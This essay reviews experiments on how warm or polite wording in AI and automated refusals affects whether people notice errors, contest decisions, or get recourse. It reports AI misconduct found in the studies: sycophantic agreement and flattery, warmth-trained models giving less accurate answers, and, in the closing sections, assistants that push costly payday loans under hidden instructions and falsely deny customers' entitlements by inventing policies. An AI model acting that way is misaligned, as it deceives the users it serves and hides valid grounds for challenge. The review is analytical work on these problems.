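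Applicants given the "what if" explanation read that the bank would have agreed to a loan lasting less than 12 months or, strangely, to a larger loan of €3,000 to €4,000. The explanation didn't mention sex, because an applicant can't change that. Everyone in these groups had read beforehand that the algorithm used the applicant's sex, but the explanation drew their attention to ways of getting a loan instead of grounds for challenging the refusal.

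John-Mathews argues that companies will tend to select this kind of explanation even if nobody intends to hide anything. Like the lender that tests its letters every month, a bank that keeps whichever explanation draws the least criticism will favor one that hides discrimination. The experiment supports the claim that some explanations draw less criticism of a wrongful decision, but it doesn't show that banks choose their explanations this way.

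The table of points also contained a mistake that participants could have used to challenge the refusal. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the bank accepts anyone with more than 210 points, and the explanation of the sexist refusal gives the applicant's total as 201. But the points for her seven characteristics add up to 243, so she should have got the loan under the bank's rule. The printed sum includes only six numbers and seems to belong to the other version of the table, which leaves out sex.

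If participants saw the table in this form, the experiment accidentally tested whether people notice an error when they have everything they need to find it. They wanted to contest the decision no more than people who had no explanation. This gives some reason to doubt that complete information is enough, but it is only suggestive. The error may exist only in the appendix, and people who imagine a refusal have less reason to check the addition than people who need the money. Finding this error also takes seven look-ups and an addition, whereas the woman with the payslip would only have to compare one date with one limit.

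Participants' ability to criticize an explanation also varied with education. John-Mathews excluded the "what if" groups and compared reactions to the sexist refusal and the ordinary one. Participants with higher education wanted to contest the sexist refusal significantly more (78% against 47% on the paper's measure), while those without it wanted to contest the two almost equally (36% against 32%). An average over all customers can therefore hide a larger loss of valid challenges among people with less education.

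These figures all describe what people wanted to do about an imaginary refusal. People who say they would contest a decision may not do it, just as most users who were shown the AppealMod form abandoned appeals they had already begun. A wording could make people less willing to contest a decision without reducing actual appeals, if the people it affected would never have appealed anyway. The e-commerce experiment did record what customers did, but not which of them were right.

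Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, show why explanations that offer recourse appeal to both sides. They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. Every letter included the same polite expressions of regret, thanks and hope of seeing the applicant again, so differences in the ratings can't have come from courtesy. Participants rated a letter more favorably if it gave a reason, such as insufficient income, than if it gave none. They gave the best ratings to letters that listed changes that would improve their chances, such as earning 10% more or borrowing 10% less.

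Such advice is useful if the refusal was correct. If the bank had misread the applicant's income, a suggestion to borrow 10% less would be harmful, because she could follow it, get a smaller loan and never learn of the mistake.

### Courtesy from a machine

Most of these experiments varied the explanation but not how politely it was worded. Others tested whether people feel that a machine can treat them with respect. If they don't, arguments based on how people respond to courteous judges, managers and shop assistants may not apply to algorithms.

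Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, asked 209 healthcare workers to imagine that either a person or an automated system had turned down their vacation request. The workers rated interpersonal justice higher when a person decided, and thought that people gave them more of a say but automated systems were more consistent. Leaving out the explanation lowered their ratings of informational justice only when a person had decided, perhaps because they didn't expect a scheduling program to explain itself. A lender might therefore lose less goodwill by sending an unexplained refusal from "our automated system" than from a named employee, although the applicant needs the reason just as much either way.

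The advantage of human decision-makers may be smaller for bad news than for good. In another experiment, North American workers imagined decisions about matters such as hiring, training and dismissal. They felt that a manager treated them with more respect than an AI did when the decision went their way, but there was no significant difference when it didn't. Some commented that an AI can't be respectful or disrespectful. Rotterdam School of Management reports that customers reacted better to being accepted by a human-like algorithm than by an ordinary one, but that having a human work in the background didn't improve their reactions.

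People may instead judge how well an AI treats them by how much it tells them. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 921 Austrians imagined an unpleasant job interview and then a rejection, from either a human recruiter or an AI. Some rejection letters explained that the best candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience and a background in senior management and the industry. This explanation raised ratings of interpersonal treatment by about half a point on a five-point scale when the recruiter was an AI, but by at most 0.2 points when the recruiter was human. An AI that gave an explanation scored slightly higher for treatment than a human who gave none (2.21 against 2.06).

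The explanation added no sympathy, yet people felt that the company had treated them better. This is encouraging for those who defend courtesy on grounds of dignity, because it suggests that a company can show respect in an automated refusal by giving reasons. But the explanation was about the successful candidates, and rejected applicants could not check it, so a false one would presumably have raised the ratings just as much.

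None of these experiments compared a warm refusal with a plain one from the same machine, so they show how people respond to different decision-makers and explanations, but not how they respond to warmth. Samvav's 2025 master's thesis, *How do user-friendly explanations influence customer reactions to algorithmic failures?*, did vary empathy. Participants, mostly students and young adults, saw a social media platform recommend offensive content about losing belly fat. They then received an empathetic message, a technical explanation, both or neither. Only the combination made people significantly more satisfied than no message (*p* = 0.047). The technical explanation alone narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056), and empathy alone had no significant effect (*p* = 0.12).

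Each of these *p*-values comes from comparing one message with no message, and they are too close together to show that any message worked better than another. They therefore don't show that empathy works only with an explanation. The participants also knew that the recommendation was offensive, so the thesis's findings don't cover errors that people haven't noticed yet.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how apologetic or empathetic a chatbot was and then counted complaints or appeals. Customers can reply to a chatbot's apology, which they could not do with the emails in the Uber experiment by Halperin and colleagues. A customer might take "I'm so sorry about this" as the end of the matter or ask what went wrong.

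## Whether a warm assistant makes people miss its errors

Suppose the refused applicant asks the lender's chatbot what happened, and it replies, "Great question! We couldn't accept your payslip because it was more than 60 days old." The mistake is in the reply, but she will catch it only if she doubts the answer enough to check. Taking the chatbot's word for it would be overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers often measure overreliance with quiz questions because they can decide in advance which of the AI's answers are false. Two such experiments varied the chatbot's tone and got opposite results.

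### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw a chatbot confidently name the Anopheles mosquito.

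The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. They rewrote the neutral answers to make the warm ones, adding emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The facts stayed the same, so this experiment comes closer to isolating warmth than the e-commerce experiment did. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

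People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. In a logistic model, warmth multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 2.05 (coefficient 0.72, standard error 0.33, *p* = .030). The model implies that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer to a typical question about 35% of the time with the neutral chatbot and about 53% of the time with the warm one.

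The true effect could be much smaller or larger than 18 percentage points. If the neutral figure is exactly 35%, the 95% confidence interval for the warm chatbot runs from 37% to 68%. The average difference across all participants would also be smaller than 18 points, because some people nearly always agreed with the chatbot and others hardly ever did.

Warmth had no significant effect on how often people answered these questions correctly (*p* = .347). People could accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers without scoring lower because each question had four options, so some may have switched to the chatbot's wrong option from another wrong one. The estimate did point towards a loss of accuracy, which the experiment may have been too small to detect. An applicant who is mistakenly refused can only accept the refusal or question it, so any extra agreement would be an extra missed error.

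Warmth also didn't significantly change whether people asked the chatbot anything else or visited other websites. Habit mattered far more, as 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth had its effect later, when people had found conflicting information and had to decide which source to believe. They call this influence subconscious, noting that only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of those seven saw it as a reason for distrust. But the experiment didn't test whether people were aware of the influence, and few people list everything that affected their choices in a short written answer.

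Another problem is that the statistical model adjusts for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which they reported after seeing its answers. If the warm tone made the chatbot seem more capable, the adjustment removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Adjusting for such variables can also create differences that tone didn't cause. A simple comparison of how often each group accepted wrong answers would be easier to interpret.

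### Sensitivity and response bias

People who accept more errors may have become worse at noticing them, or more willing to accept answers in general. Counting accepted errors can't show which. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from *response bias*, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting answers.

Imagine three people who each judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

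| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (A′) | Bias (B″) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 0.79 | −0.20 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 0.79 | +0.20 |
| Chloe | 80 | 20 | 0.88 | 0 |

Ben accepts half as many wrong answers as Ana, but only because he is more suspicious of every answer, and he also rejects 20 more right answers than she does. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is the same. Chloe's is higher, because she accepts as few wrong answers as Ben and still accepts every right answer that Ana does.

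The last two columns use standard formulas. If *H* is the share of right answers a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones, then A′ = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)]. A′ is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. B″ = [*H*(1 − *H*) − *F*(1 − *F*)] / [*H*(1 − *H*) + *F*(1 − *F*)]. Positive values of B″ indicate caution and negative ones leniency.

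In these terms, the warm chatbot made people more like Ana. It also increased agreement with *right* answers, by a coefficient of 0.66, though this narrowly missed significance (*p* = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficient for those was 0.72, and so small a difference isn't evidence that warmth makes errors in particular harder to notice. Warmth seems more likely to have made people more willing to agree in general. Even that is uncertain, because the effect of warmth narrowly missed significance when they analysed all the answers together (*p* = .077).

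### Polite answers and better detection

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) reports an experiment designed around signal detection. The researchers gave 30 difficult quiz questions to 196 students at a university and a military academy. Of these, 76 worked alone, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. The simulated chatbot gave false answers to nine randomly selected questions. For the polite version, a commercial AI model rewrote each answer to include "politeness markers", expressions such as "with respect" that make the reader less likely to feel slighted.

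Students with the polite chatbot accepted fewer false answers. Pak and colleagues report a sensitivity (A′) of 0.80 with the polite chatbot and 0.79 with the neutral one. Bias (B″) was 0.20 with the polite chatbot and 0.10 with the neutral one, so the polite group was also more cautious. The researchers call the effects modest. Their statistical models, which included the students' institution as well as the chatbot's tone, explained 8% of the variation in sensitivity and 12% in bias. Quiz scores were 69% with the polite chatbot, 68% with the neutral one and 39% without a chatbot.

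The published rates seem to need correcting, however. As published, the polite group accepted 62% of right answers and 20% of false ones. At those rates, the group could have scored at most 67%, even if everyone who rejected a false answer then chose the correct option. The figures add up only if they are shares of all 30 questions. Nine of the 30 answers were false, so 20% of all questions would mean the group accepted six of those nine.

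The corrected figures can be set beside the estimates for a typical participant in the other experiment:

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral | 75% | 35% |
| Yazan and colleagues, warm | 85% | 53% |
| Pak and colleagues, neutral | 91% | 83% |
| Pak and colleagues, polite | 89% | 67% |

The correction makes the benefit of politeness look larger. With A′ recalculated from these group averages, sensitivity rises from 0.64 with the neutral chatbot to 0.73 with the polite one. The finding that students were more cautious with the polite chatbot is less secure. The recalculated B″ is negative for both groups, which means both were lenient, and the polite group was slightly more so (−0.37 against −0.28). By another common measure of bias, the criterion *c*, the polite group was still more cautious. Students with the polite chatbot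 still accepted two thirds of its false answers.

Trust can't easily explain the difference, because the two groups' ratings of trust in the chatbot did not differ significantly. But the polite group found the task more mentally demanding (4.71 against 3.75). Pak and colleagues infer that politeness made students pay more attention. They also suggest that a polite chatbot may have been a novelty.

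### Why the experiments might disagree

The two experiments may conflict because one tested formal politeness and the other tested friendliness. The choice of measure explains little of the conflict, because both recorded how often people accepted a false answer. "With respect" is formal and somewhat distant, whereas "Amazing question!" and a string of emojis sound like a friend. Readers might relax when an assistant sounds friendly and pay closer attention when it sounds formal. The warm refusal message to the loan applicant, with its "thank you so much" and "we're so sorry", is closer to friendliness than to formal politeness.

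But in a later experiment, the same Dutch team found that friendliness doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that planned to install flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant's warm version again used praise and emojis.

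Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. With the warm assistant, participants' confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less than with the neutral one, on a scale from 0 to 100 (*p* = .031). Tone didn't detectably change their decisions (*p* = .607). In every version of the experiment, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise looked like an attempt to persuade. They also note that participants had nothing at stake, and so may not have felt the uncertainty in which warmth had previously seemed to matter. The experiment can't show whether warmth hides errors, because neither the experts nor the assistant was right, but it does show that the same kind of friendliness can have opposite effects on different tasks.

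In *Rel-A.I* (2024), a simple greeting changed how warm and how competent people thought a language model was, and the model didn't seem less competent as it seemed warmer. These perceptions were correlated with how much people relied on it. Perhaps emojis in a discussion of flood risk reduce an assistant's credibility, while a greeting doesn't.

The polite answers may also have differed from the neutral ones in more than politeness. Pak and colleagues print one example of each, about who designed Hearst Castle in California. Both false versions credit an invented Italian immigrant. The neutral one ends with the claim that his surviving drawings have sold for millions. The polite one ends with the claim that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which could easily make a reader doubt it. The polite version is also clumsier, and the polite false answers were about ten words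 longer on average. If other polite answers had similar flaws, those flaws rather than the politeness may be why students worked harder and caught more errors.

Feedback may be the most important difference between the two studies. Pak and colleagues told students after each question whether they had answered correctly, and had them rate the chatbot's expertise and trustworthiness before every answer. A student who had just lost a mark by believing the chatbot had a reason to read the next answer more carefully. The procedure Yazan and colleagues describe included no such feedback.

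In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted consistently accurate assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. People started out trusting and became sceptical only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The experiments didn't vary warmth, so they can't show whether feedback reverses its effect, but they suggest that polite wording could help people catch errors only if they can find out that the chatbot makes mistakes.

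Chance could also explain part of the conflict. Yazan and colleagues' result is statistically weaker, because its confidence interval extends almost to no effect and it was one of several tests. The drop in accepted false answers that Pak and colleagues found is much less likely to be due to chance (*p* < .001), but they changed more than the tone of the text, so the cause is less clear. Neither experiment is strong enough to justify dismissing the other.

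### When flattery looks false

Warmth might protect people if they recognised it as flattery. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this with 224 Americans who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral, and either shifted towards their opinion or kept giving both sides. Shifting towards a user's opinion is a form of sycophancy when the model sacrifices accuracy to agree with or please the user.

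Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Agreed with the user | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral in tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made the neutral one seem more authentic (*p* = .033 for the interaction). Sun and Wang suggest that people suspect a motive when a chatbot both praises and agrees with them, but take agreement in a neutral tone as honest. The result for the neutral chatbot is more worrying, because it implies that a chatbot could mislead people more easily by dropping the compliments.

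*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that people could often sense when the chatbot was trying too hard to please them, but the ratings support a milder claim. Authenticity ratings differed by about half a point, and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81. But praise also made the chatbot feel more like a person, and people who felt this trusted it more.

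Other research found that people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who got advice about personal conflicts from a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. People who want to hear that they were right in a quarrel may be less suspicious of agreement than people chatting about cars.

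Even when people become suspicious of a chatbot, they don't necessarily reject its answers. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes 16 participants who used a sycophantic model throughout a three-part task and followed its answers every time, without access to the correct ones. Fifteen of them said afterwards that the answers were neither reliable nor accurate. Flattery was also the strategy most associated with success among the persuaders that Jones and colleagues studied. This is only a correlation, and an assistant may praise people more once they start to agree with it.

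A lender's chatbot that refuses a loan kindly compliments the applicant while holding its position. Sun and Wang found no sign that this combination arouses suspicion. Their complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it held its position than when it gave way. Compliments did lower its perceived authenticity when it gave way, but that combination is more likely to come from an adviser that praises the applicant's reasoning and assures her that the lender is wrong.

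### From quiz answers to refusals

In all these experiments, people judged answers to factual questions or discussed opinions and conflicts. None of them received, or could appeal, a decision that denied them something. A refused applicant could therefore be either more or less likely than these participants to miss a warm assistant's errors.

The applicant, who stands to lose a $6,000 loan, has more at stake than the participants whom Yazan and colleagues paid £0.10 per question. People who ask a chatbot for help with a quiz also want its answer to be right, since that saves them work, whereas the applicant hopes the refusal is wrong and so has a motive to look for a flaw.

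She may also know more than the participants in the Dutch quiz, who rated their familiarity with its topics at only about 2 out of 7. Most people can't recall the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a human right, but the applicant can find the date on her own payslip. However, participants who considered themselves more familiar with a topic were *more* likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it (*p* = .008). The applicant should benefit from having the document that contradicts the chatbot, not from a general sense that she understands loans.

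A friendly presentation can also sway people with expertise. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India mocked-up advice from four chatbots on questions like those they handle at work, such as when to vaccinate a newborn. Half of the advice was wrong. The workers preferred a chatbot that presented itself as a friend and told stories about fellow health workers, but they often trusted it when it was wrong. Their least favorite chatbot wrote in the formal voice of the health department, and it prompted them to pause and cross-check.

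This experiment is closer to the applicant's situation because the workers had relevant knowledge of their own. But the friendly chatbot also attributed its advice to a colleague, as in "Radhika, an ASHA in your area" (ASHA is the Indian term for these workers). A colleague's experience is a kind of evidence that someone could reasonably give weight to, and a lender's apology contains no comparable evidence.

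In other respects the applicant is worse off than the people in these experiments. Quiz-takers could look up the answer online, but she can't look up what the lender's software read on her payslip. If she accepts a mistaken explanation, the case ends and she may never find out it was wrong, whereas the students with the polite chatbot found out within seconds whether they had been right to believe it.

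## Whether assistants trained for warmth give worse accounts of a decision

In the quiz experiments, the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same wrong answers, so the experiments tested only how readers react to tone. Warmth could also do harm if training a model to sound kind makes it wrong more often. People who ask such a model about a refusal would then get more bad explanations, however carefully they read them.

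### Five models trained to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on versions of five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5. All five versions came out between July and September 2024, more than two years ago.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, and instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned the five models (trained them further) on the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, they asked each model questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

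All five models made more mistakes after the warmth training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Overall, they rose by an estimated 7.4 points, from original rates that ranged between 4% and 35%.

The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes particular models and kinds of message. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), instead gives "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", a much weaker claim. If a model used to get 20 answers in 100 wrong, 10% more mistakes would make 22, while an increase of 10 percentage points would make 30.

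Some of the warm models' answers were vague rather than false. In an example from the press release, the original model's answer confirmed that the moon landings were real and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model's answer was that there were "lots of differing opinions" about them. A similarly vague answer from a lender's assistant about the date on a payslip would not help the applicant.

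The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'.

| What the message contained | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
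| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger did not significantly change the gap. A refused applicant could easily express both sadness and a mistaken belief. The woman with the payslip might tell the lender's assistant that she feels awful and thinks her credit score caused the refusal. If the assistant agrees, she'll have no reason to look at the payslip.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

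Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional ("cold") style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. In 79% of the comparisons, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones.

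The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that ran only these tests before releasing a friendlier assistant would probably notice nothing wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm examples may have differed in more than warmth. They compared only a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed cases where GPT-4o softened the facts along with the tone, and the models could have learned vagueness from those examples. This would weaken the claim that warmth itself causes errors, but a company that makes its training examples the same way could still end up with a model that makes the same errors.

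Instead of retraining a model, a lender could tell it to be warm in the written instructions that precede each conversation. When the researchers did this with three of the models, accuracy often fell too, but by less and not as consistently as after retraining. The largest falls were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, when the user had stated a mistaken belief.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller loss of accuracy in a lender's assistant. The models in this study answered from memory, whereas an assistant can be given the lender's rule and the applicant's record. Comparing a date with a 60-day limit is also more like the mathematics test, where warmth did not reduce accuracy, than like a medical question. However, the mathematics problems did not include sad remarks or mistaken guesses.

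The other reason is that models have changed since 2024. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared how 60 models behaved in nine scenes where a user pressured them, and found that newer models held their position more often than older ones. Newer models might therefore be less likely to agree with a sad customer's mistake, though the comparison doesn't show how warmth training would affect them. How a model held its position, for instance by naming the user's feeling or offering an alternative, depended on which company had made it. A lender that switched to another company's model could change how sympathetic its refusals sounded without rewriting its instructions.

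### True reasons that don't help

An explanation can also fail without containing any mistake. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. A model given the rules and the application correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

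Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, with the request itself unchanged. A refusal may have several independent reasons, each a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact, other than the request, from every reason. In the housing case, the assets are one reason and the home is another, so an explanation that cites only the assets is not recourse-valid. When no two reasons share a fact, a recourse-valid explanation has to cite at least as many facts as there are reasons.

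Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for refusals. The refusals were based on seven sets of rules, three for US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four for access to computer systems. When a refusal had several reasons, five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Eleven small open models, which anyone can download and run cheaply, did so in 23% to 70%. Performance fell as the number of independent reasons rose.

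| Independent reasons | Small models, short explanation | Small models, told to name every reason | Leading models, short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to name every reason, raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90% by between 14 and 61 points. It raised the leading models' scores by at most 5 points. Telling three small models to say exactly what the person would need to change didn't help, though that prompt also limited them to four sentences. US guidance advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Arunkumar points out that a lender can follow this guidance and still leave out a reason that will lead to another refusal.

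The information given to the model also matters. The best open model gave recourse in 97% of cases when it was given the rules, but in only 58% when it was given just the request and the decision. On public housing, its score fell from 100% to 15%. Three small models did much better, averaging 95%, when the decision system supplied a list of every reason. A lender that owns the system could supply the same kind of list and use the model only to put it into plain English.

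Checking whether explanations are true won't reveal this problem. When Arunkumar had three models rate the correctness of the reasons from 1 to 5, each gave at least 84% of explanations a 4 or 5. Between an explanation that offered recourse and one that didn't, these ratings would favor the one that offered recourse only 56% to 62% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna rated whether acting on the explanation would work, its ratings favored the one that offered recourse 97% of the time.

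Even the recourse scores overstate how useful the explanations are. An explanation counts as successful if some change to the facts it cites would alter the decision, even if the explanation never suggests that change or nobody could make it, such as a change to a person's age. In a version of the test that addressed the applicant directly, 13 models, including two leading ones, gave advice that worked as written in only 8% to 56% of explanations.

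The family in the example has no valid challenge, because it breaks both rules. But leaving out reasons can also hide mistakes. When any one reason is enough for a refusal, the refusal is wrong only if every reason is mistaken. Suppose the agency overvalued the family's savings and recorded somebody else's house as theirs. The family might not question the valuation, but it would notice the house at once. An explanation that mentions only the savings leaves out the error the family would more easily notice. If the family still gets the valuation corrected, the agency will refuse it again because of the house, and the family will have had no chance to prepare.

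Arunkumar did not vary warmth, so the study can't show whether a warm model leaves out more reasons than a plain one. It may, since the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues gave answers that were 16% shorter on average, and three small models in Arunkumar's study gave recourse more often when they could write at length. Sympathy would also take up part of the shorter answer. Researchers could test this without human participants by having the original, warm and cold versions of a model explain the same refusals and scoring the explanations by Arunkumar's method.

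### Agreement in two roles

Sycophancy also occurs in models that weren't specifically trained for warmth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* measured how common it is in 11 models, including GPT-4o, using requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and statements about harmful acts. The researchers report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure seems to mean percentage points, because the figures for the three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47) average about 49.

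The quarrels came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. An adviser that did this as often would tell many refused applicants that they had a case when they didn't. Suppose 100 refused applicants consult it, and the lender was wrong to refuse 10 of them. If the adviser encourages those 10 and 51% of the others, and everyone it encourages appeals, the lender will receive about 56 appeals, of which only 18% are valid. Reviewers who see mostly invalid appeals may then read the valid ones less carefully. But an adviser might do better with refusals than with quarrels, because it can check a payslip against a written rule.

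Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a dispute with a lender, that view includes the rule the lender applied. An applicant who is told only that she has been treated badly may write an angry appeal that never mentions the date on her payslip, so a sycophantic adviser could weaken even a valid challenge.

An adviser can also be too deferential to the organization. *Blind Refusal* (2026) is about models that refuse to help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Its coding scheme counts a reply as helpful only if the user could then do what they had asked about, so replies that only offer sympathy or redirect the user to another channel don't qualify. That is sensible for studying evasion, but an adviser that directed a refused applicant to the lender's review form would be doing its job. The scheme also records whether a model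 considers that the rule's application may be unfair. An adviser that took the 60-day rule and the lender's reading of the payslip for granted would fail to consider this, even if it sounded apologetic.

Sycophancy can have the opposite effect in the lender's own assistant, because the assistant can please the applicant without conceding anything. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* points out that a model can affirm a person while disagreeing with what they literally said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" comforts them even though it contradicts them. A lender's assistant could similarly tell the applicant that she did everything she could and that her disappointment makes sense, without changing the refusal.

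The effect of sycophancy would depend on what the applicant already believed. If she said she probably didn't earn enough, a sycophantic assistant might agree, and she would drop the matter. If she said the lender had misread her payslip, the assistant might agree with that too, unless its instructions told it to defend the decision. Sycophancy would therefore do the most harm to applicants who hadn't noticed the mistake.

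A colder tone may not be enough to prevent this. In one of the study's experiments, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or didn't. Endorsement raised their belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale. The reply's tone, either warm and human or neutral and machine-like, made no significant difference to this belief or to their willingness to make amends. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but it suggests that a lender should worry more about what its assistant agrees with than about how friendly it sounds.

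### Assistants that work for the company

A lender's assistant follows instructions that the applicant can't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier experiments on how such instructions affect advice. In one, a travel assistant's instructions described its site's sponsorship deal with certain airlines. Ten open models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9% of trials. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%.

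In another experiment, Maier and colleagues instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders. The user described being in financial distress, as many refused borrowers are. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted these lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted promotion with a keyword search, which they estimate misclassified under 2% of replies. A refused applicant who asks a lender's assistant what to do next could therefore get a friendly recommendation of a much more expensive loan when she should be asking for a review.

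A model can also favor its employer without hiding anything. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) finds that models can openly mention an executive's bonus and treat it as a business reason, when they should treat it as an interest to set aside. In one trial, the CEO's bonus depended on operating income reaching $9.8 million, and the model's reasoning included a calculation that ending a research program would raise income above that target. By analogy, an assistant might truthfully tell a customer that the company needs to limit refunds, as if this settled whether the customer was entitled to one.

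*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether models deny customers what a written rule entitles them to. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 cases in eight areas, including retail refunds, security deposits, billing disputes and health-insurance claims. In 64 cases, the customer was in the right. Each of 18 models first answered a neutral question about what the rule required. The researchers scored only the cases where it answered correctly, so ignorance couldn't explain a false denial. The model then received a private business goal, such as keeping refund money in-house, and dealt with a customer played by another model. In one version, the instructions never mentioned lying, and in another they told the model to lie.

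The models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases on average when given only the business goal. The table shows results for some models when the simulated customer had little trust in them.

| Model | Business goal only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
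| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

The rate of false claims varied greatly between models, and newer models didn't always make fewer. Given only a business goal, Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims about four times as often as its predecessor. The false claims were usually invented policies, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages. An invented policy looks like the specific, checkable reason that a good explanation should contain, but it helps the customer only if she can compare it with the real policy.

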